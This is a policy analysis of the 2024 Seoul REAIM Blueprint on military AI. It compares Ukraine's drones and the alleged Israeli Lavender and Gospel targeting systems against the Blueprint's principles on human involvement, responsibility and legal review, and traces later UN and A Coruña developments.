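The allegations and Israel's denial had been public for five months when the delegates met in Seoul. General Lee mentioned the Israel-Hamas war in the first plenary, and The Korea Times opened its report on the summit with Ukraine and "the latest conflicts in the Middle East". The most direct criticism of Israel on record from the summit was made in private.

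Two days after the summit, Rosen reported in an article for Carnegie Council that Chinese representatives in one of the breakout sessions had "privately expressed concern about Israel's use of AI in Gaza". She does not name the representatives, identify the session, or say whether she heard the remarks herself. Both officials and private participants attended the summit, so it is also unclear whether the representatives were speaking for their government.

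Rosen took the remarks as a sign that states which disagree on documents can still share a sense of urgency. The remarks may also have had a political purpose, since Israel is a close ally of the United States, China's main rival.

She herself criticised Israel publicly, noting that it had endorsed none of the initiatives and was already using AI on the battlefield in Gaza. Later in the article she urged American diplomats to win more support for the US-led declaration, particularly from "allies who may be among the worst abusers of this technology". She did not name Israel in that sentence, but it is the only such ally the article discusses. She also suggested that governments could begin with risks that had already materialised, such as the use of decision-support systems in targeting. None of the remarks she quotes from her panel concern Gaza.

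A week after the summit, three academics in Australia, Assaad, Sanders and Liivoja, published *Global powers are grappling with ‘responsible’ use of military AI* in The Conversation, a website where researchers write for the general public. They wrote that Israel had used Gospel and Lavender to help decide which locations and people to target. They stated this as fact, although the IDF denies using Lavender in this way. They gave it as an example of the growing military use of AI, alongside the war in Ukraine.

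Human Rights Watch published its study of the Israeli tools on 10 September 2024, the day the summit adopted the Blueprint. The study does not mention the summit, so the date is weak evidence that the organisation was trying to influence the delegates.

### The 2026 exchange in Geneva

Campaigners cited Gaza much more directly in June 2026, when UN members and non-governmental organisations met in Geneva for three days to discuss military AI. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls it the first such gathering under UN auspices.

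Human Rights Watch's briefing *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) uses Israel's Lavender targeting system as its example of automation bias. It cites the system's known error rate and says that intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds checking each name, though +972 Magazine had this figure from one officer. The briefing also makes an argument about the duty of precautions that closely fits the Gaza allegations. A lack of time can limit which precautions are feasible, but Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot use this excuse if it created the time pressure itself by choosing a faster, AI-based method.

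The organisation called for an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until states have rules that guarantee meaningful human control. It criticised the REAIM documents for their abstract language of "responsibility", which in its view may obscure states' existing duties under international law. It cited Rosen's article on the Seoul summit to illustrate the gap between principles and practice.

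On 15 June, the first day of the exchange, a coalition that included Access Now and Amnesty International released the *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, which made broader demands. It calls on states to stop using AI in military targeting and on companies to stop supplying it for that purpose. The signatories include 137 organisations, two of them Korean (BDS Korea and the Korea Future Policy Institute), and 165 individuals, many of whom work at Google. They argue that Israel's use of Lavender, Gospel and "Where's Daddy?" may help hide international crimes behind an appearance of objectivity. They also say that keeping a "human in the loop" does not solve the problem, because a person under pressure may approve the system's recommendations without scrutiny.

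The signatories presented Gaza as the precedent for a more recent case, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran earlier in 2026, which reportedly hit nearly 2,000 targets in the first 48 hours. Their statement mentions neither the Geneva meeting nor the Seoul summit. *WCC signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare* (2026), a news item from the World Council of Churches, one of the signatories, does connect the statement with the Geneva meeting.

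Israel and the United States took no active part in the discussions, according to Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026) in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*. The three, who work for the civil society groups ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, objected that the official sessions treated data as a neutral technical input. For a system like Lavender, which reportedly scores people using mass surveillance, how a state collects the data behind it is a human rights question before anyone selects a target. Joris and her colleagues heard such concerns mainly at side events. The official sessions ended with general agreement that more exchanges were needed, but no consensus on their form.

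## The two wars measured against the Blueprint's principles

Ministers held up Ukraine's drones as a success, while campaigners cited Gaza as a warning. The speeches and statements on record from September 2024 are only weak evidence that officials preferred to cite Ukraine and critics preferred to cite Gaza.

### Who named which war

South Korea's foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, named neither war. He said in *Opening Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (2024) that recent years had seen "the most serious acts of aggression", which challenged the rules-based international order. He named no country, but he probably had Russia's invasion of Ukraine in mind, since the organisers had excluded Russia because of it. He also recalled that states adopted the Geneva Conventions only after the world wars had killed countless people, and he urged the delegates not to wait as long to write norms for AI.

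A day later, in *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (2024), he listed escalation and biased algorithms among AI's risks, and greater precision and less harm to civilians among its benefits. He did not cite any war as an example of these risks or benefits.

Singapore's defence minister, Ng Eng Hen, named neither war in two speeches at the summit. In *Remarks by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen* (2024), delivered at a lunch on the second day, he argued that rules work best early in a technology's development, and hoped that governments would one day be glad they had "pre-empted problems". By then Ukraine was flying drones with terminal guidance and Israel had reportedly been using Lavender for months, so some of the problems already existed. At the ministerial roundtable, Ng spoke about Singapore's principles for military AI and the regional consultations before the summit.

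Critics outside government were more direct. Before the summit, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, published *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024). It cited Israel's use in Gaza of a system that suggested human targets and American use of decision-support systems in Iraq and Syria, but did not mention Ukraine.

| Who | Role | War named |
|---|---|---|
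| Kim Yong-hyun | South Korea's defence minister | Ukraine |
| General Lee Young-soo | Chief of South Korea's air force | Both |
| Cho Tae-yul | South Korea's foreign minister | Neither |
| Ng Eng Hen | Singapore's defence minister | Neither |
| The Korea Times | Newspaper | Ukraine, and "the Middle East" |
| Chinese representatives, in private | Unclear | Gaza |
| Stop Killer Robots | Campaign group | Gaza |
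| Assaad, Sanders and Liivoja | Academics | Both |

Of the four officials, only Kim named Ukraine alone, and none publicly named Gaza alone. That is consistent with a preference for citing Ukraine, but one speech cannot establish it. Two of the four named neither war, and the general and the academics mentioned them together. Few of the summit's breakout sessions and national statements are on the public record.

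Another possible explanation is diplomatic. Israel had a delegation at the summit and Russia did not, so a host could praise Ukraine without offending anyone present, but criticising Israel would have embarrassed a guest.

### Scope, law and legal review

No speaker on record applied a numbered paragraph of the Blueprint to either war. Joyce Lee of Reuters linked the document as a whole to Ukraine's drones, and Rosen suggested that governments begin with decision-support systems in targeting. Any more precise link between the Blueprint and the wars is an inference from its text and from what journalists and researchers have reported about the systems.

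Paragraph 4 covers both cases. A drone with terminal guidance is an AI-enabled weapon even though a pilot chooses its target, and Lavender and Gospel are decision-support systems for combat operations. Neither case is central to the older talks on autonomous weapons, so the wider scope that the Netherlands and South Korea wanted makes a difference. However, the paragraph is tentative. It gives examples of what a list of applications deserving attention "could include", and being listed has no stated consequence.

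Paragraph 7, on compliance with international law, adds no new duty, because humanitarian law already binds both armies whatever their governments endorse. It raises the sharpest legal question in Gaza. Commanders must judge proportionality for each strike, but the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said the same limit on civilian deaths applied to every suspected junior militant. If they are right, which the IDF disputes, the problem is a rule that people made, and better software would not fix it. In Ukraine, a pilot who confirms a tank by eye raises fewer doubts than one who locks on to a minivan through poor analogue video.

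Cho mentioned legal review, the subject of paragraph 11, as one of the concrete measures delegates should discuss. For Ukraine, the difficulty is deciding what to review. A cheap guidance module can change how an existing drone behaves, so each combination of drone and software might need its own review.

Ukraine is a party to Additional Protocol I but Israel is not, so Article 36 does not bind Israel as a treaty rule.

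### Responsibility, reliability and explanation

Under paragraph 9(c), nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. But the paragraph does not specify who has to answer for a bad strike, so those involved could blame one another. In Ukraine, responsibility could fall on the pilot who locked on to the target, the commander who sent the drone or the company that wrote the software. In Gaza, the candidates include the officer who approved a name, whoever set the score at which someone became a target, the commanders who allowed staff to skip further checks, and the engineers who chose the training data.

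Governments had noticed this gap before the summit. Afina's *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance*, written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), summarises five regional consultations. States generally agreed that commanders remain responsible for their operations, and some wanted to explore the liability of companies and individual developers, which the Blueprint does not address. The Blueprint's general principle of human responsibility remains popular. At the UN talks in June 2026, India's ambassador said that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", according to NDTV.

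Paragraph 9(d) calls for safeguards against malfunctions and biased data but sets no acceptable error rate. The published figures for Ukraine's drones show how often they reach a target, so they can count a hit as a success even if the pilot chose the wrong target. A fair test would also count misidentified targets and drones that the software steered away from the chosen point, but no such count is public.

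The Israeli army, by contrast, reportedly did test Lavender's accuracy, which is the kind of safeguard that 9(d) encourages. But according to the officers, the army used the result to justify dropping a second safeguard, the manual examination of the intelligence behind each name. An army could cite the test as evidence of responsible conduct, even though it led to more errors getting through.

The two systems differ most under 9(f), which concerns whether personnel can understand, explain and trace what a system produces. A pilot can see on the screen what the software has locked on to, at least while the video lasts. Lavender's score was much harder to interpret, because an officer who sees only a number cannot tell whether it reflects a command role or a second-hand phone. Paragraph 9(f) requires that personnel "should be able to" understand the output, but it does not require them to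 look at the reasons before they act.

### What counts as appropriate human involvement

Paragraph 9(e) calls for "appropriate human involvement", including measures "that relate to human judgement and control over the use of force". Even on the officers' account, Lavender's use can satisfy this wording, because officers set the threshold, a person approved each target, and the army had a rule for what that person should check.

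The value of that approval depends on how many mistakes the reviewer catches. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 people as targets and is wrong about 100 of them. A careful reviewer who catches half the mistakes and rejects nobody else approves 950 people, of whom 50, or 5.3%, are wrongly marked. A reviewer who approves everyone leaves the error rate at 10%, the same as with no reviewer. In both cases, the paperwork shows that a human approved every name on the final list.

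Automation bias pushes reviewers towards the second result, especially when they are short of time. Paragraph 9(f) may add to the problem, because it says personnel should be able to "trust" a system's outputs but does not mention the danger of trusting them too much.

If the IDF's account is correct and analysts verify each target independently, its practice meets the purpose of 9(e) as well as its wording. To decide between the two accounts, an investigator would need to know how long the checks took and how many recommendations the analysts rejected. Endorsing the Blueprint would not have required Israel to record or disclose either figure.

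A drone that has lost its link poses a different problem. The pilot identifies the target and activates the lock before the software takes over, whereas with Lavender the officer started from the software's output. Automation bias is therefore less likely with the drone, but there is a period before impact when nobody can intervene. For example, a drone locked on from a kilometre away and flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to arrive, and in that time a civilian may walk up to the target vehicle or its crew may surrender.

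A reasonable reading of paragraph 9(e) is that the pilot must see the target and its surroundings well enough before locking on, and must lock on from close enough that little is likely to change before impact. The paragraph can hardly require control until impact, because a gunner cannot recall a shell either. A drone that looks for another target after losing sight of the first is acting as an autonomous weapon, because its software, rather than the pilot, selects the new target. If the drone drops to the ground instead, it stays within the pilot's decision.

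Cho's concern about autonomous weapons applies to a drone that looks for a new target, but only loosely to one that follows a target its pilot chose. The Blueprint sets no limits on distance, time or fallback behaviour, so Ukraine can endorse it without changing how its pilots work.

### Did the wars change the text?

The REAIM Call to Action dates from February 2023, when Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine was a year old and the war in Gaza had not begun. The Blueprint mentions weapons, decision-support systems and legal reviews, none of which appear in the Call to Action.

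Of these additions, decision-support systems match the war in Gaza most closely, and the timing means the war could have influenced their inclusion. Other influences are just as likely, since American forces had used such systems elsewhere, and Afina lists target recognition and decision support among the general applications that states and experts discussed in the regional consultations.

The Blueprint has no equivalent of two passages in the Call to Action that describe conditions leading to automation bias. Paragraph 12 combines human oversight with a reminder of "human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities", and paragraph 13 recommends research and training on how personnel rely on AI. Drafters who had Lavender in mind would have had good reason to keep these passages. They may have thought it unnecessary to repeat them, since the Blueprint builds on the earlier document,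 but the omission still counts against the idea that Gaza shaped 9(e).

Ng told the roundtable that the consultations had enabled REAIM to turn the Call to Action into detailed recommendations, so they are the most likely place to find a trace of the wars. Afina attended all five consultations, and her report does not mention Ukraine, Israel or Gaza. The closest it comes is a remark that armies were using drones with increasingly autonomous functions in "various armed conflicts around the globe". Its examples of suppliers are Türkiye, Iran and China.

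The consultation for the Middle East and South East Europe took place in Istanbul on 23 May 2024, less than two months after the Lavender investigation appeared. According to Afina, states there were particularly concerned about non-state armed groups. Across the consultations, participants raised the risk of depending too heavily on decision-support systems without adequate training, but the report does not link this risk to any war. Afina wrote a summary and attributed few opinions to particular governments, so delegates may have named the wars without this being recorded.

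### More detail in A Coruña, less at the UN

South Korean officials said in Seoul that they would use the Blueprint as the basis for taking the subject to the UN General Assembly. The resulting resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), passed on 24 December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, according to the Assembly's record. It has the support of far more states than the Blueprint but is less specific. It repeats the Blueprint's phrase about measures relating to human judgement and control almost word for word, and asks the Secretary-General to collect states' views, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons.

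The third REAIM summit met in A Coruña in February 2026. Its outcome document, the REAIM Pathways to Action, goes into more detail than the Blueprint on several points that matter for the two wars.

| Subject | Call to Action, 2023 | Blueprint, 2024 | UN resolution, 2024 | Pathways to Action, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-support systems | No mention | On the list for policy attention | Only "systems that support military operations" | Should support human judgement, not replace it |
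| Limits of the human reviewer | Time and capacity | No mention | No mention | Training and fatigue |
| Legal review | No mention | Encourages states to develop procedures | No mention | Invites states to conduct reviews |
| Records | No mention | Personnel should be able to trace outputs | No mention | Audit trails, incident reports and after-action reviews |
| Wars named | None | None | None | None |

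The Pathways to Action address the weakness in 9(e) more directly than the Blueprint does. A tired officer who approves names in 20 seconds clearly does not fit the description in paragraph 12, and the audit trails in paragraph 18 could show outsiders how carefully people had checked. But the document is still voluntary and sets no minimum standard. Spain's foreign ministry lists 45 endorsing states in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), including Ukraine but not Israel, the United States or China.

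Klare reported that proposals at the UN talks in Geneva in June 2026 ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions about killing people. Russia opposed any binding measure. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) found that most states wanted a new process under the UN, but Russia called REAIM "destructive". Kenya announced that it would host a fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

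A separate UN conference agreed in November 2026 to develop rules on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding, according to the broadcaster CNA. In *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026), Deen attributed the demand for a treaty to the spread of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in conflicts in Ukraine, Palestine and elsewhere. That is a loose use of the term, because people still choose the targets of most Ukrainian drones. Rules on autonomous weapons would leave out Lavender and Gospel unless states defined such weapons unusually broadly.

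### The case for judging current practice

Before the summit, Stop Killer Robots argued that states seeking to shape norms for "responsible" military AI had to say whether the practice journalists were reporting was acceptable, and by what criteria. If they could not, it saw "little utility in these discussions". The group also warned that a summit with an industry exhibition might distract governments from negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly, where a small minority cannot block progress.

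The Blueprint's principle on human involvement supports this objection. The practices described by the officers and by the IDF can both satisfy it, so it gives an army little guidance about what to avoid.

Two people at the summit made comments to Reuters that effectively answer Stop Killer Robots, although neither was responding to the group. Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads the security and technology programme at UNIDIR, called the Blueprint "an incremental step forward" and saw a very high risk that many countries would refuse to engage if the process moved too fast. His programme's funders include South Korea and the Netherlands, which founded REAIM, so he had some stake in REAIM's success.

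The number of endorsements gives his argument some support, since it rose slightly between The Hague and Seoul, then fell by about a quarter for the more detailed text of 2026. But the wording may not be the reason for the fall. The United States had endorsed both earlier documents, but it voted against a UN resolution on military AI in November 2025, as Klare reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025), and it probably did not endorse the 2026 text because of a wider change of policy. China had already declined to endorse the much vaguer Blueprint. Israel endorsed none of the three texts, so cautious language did not persuade the government whose practice had attracted the most criticism.

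Brekelmans told Lee that "we will never have the whole world on board" and called incomplete compliance "a complicated dilemma". This is a serious problem for any strict agreement, because states that sign may fear giving an advantage to those that do not. The argument is a weaker defence of the Blueprint, which is so general that a state would find it hard to violate. The endorsing governments also did not need the whole world's agreement to say what they regarded as unacceptable.

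States had one good reason for caution, which was that the facts about Lavender were in dispute and a diplomatic summit is badly placed to decide whether anonymous officers or an army's press office is telling the truth. But they could have judged a hypothetical case, without naming Israel, and said whether a 20-second check of a machine's recommendation counts as appropriate human involvement. Four of the regional consultations had begun with a day of forecasting exercises that covered military decisions under time pressure, and paragraph 11 of the Blueprint invites participants to share case studies.
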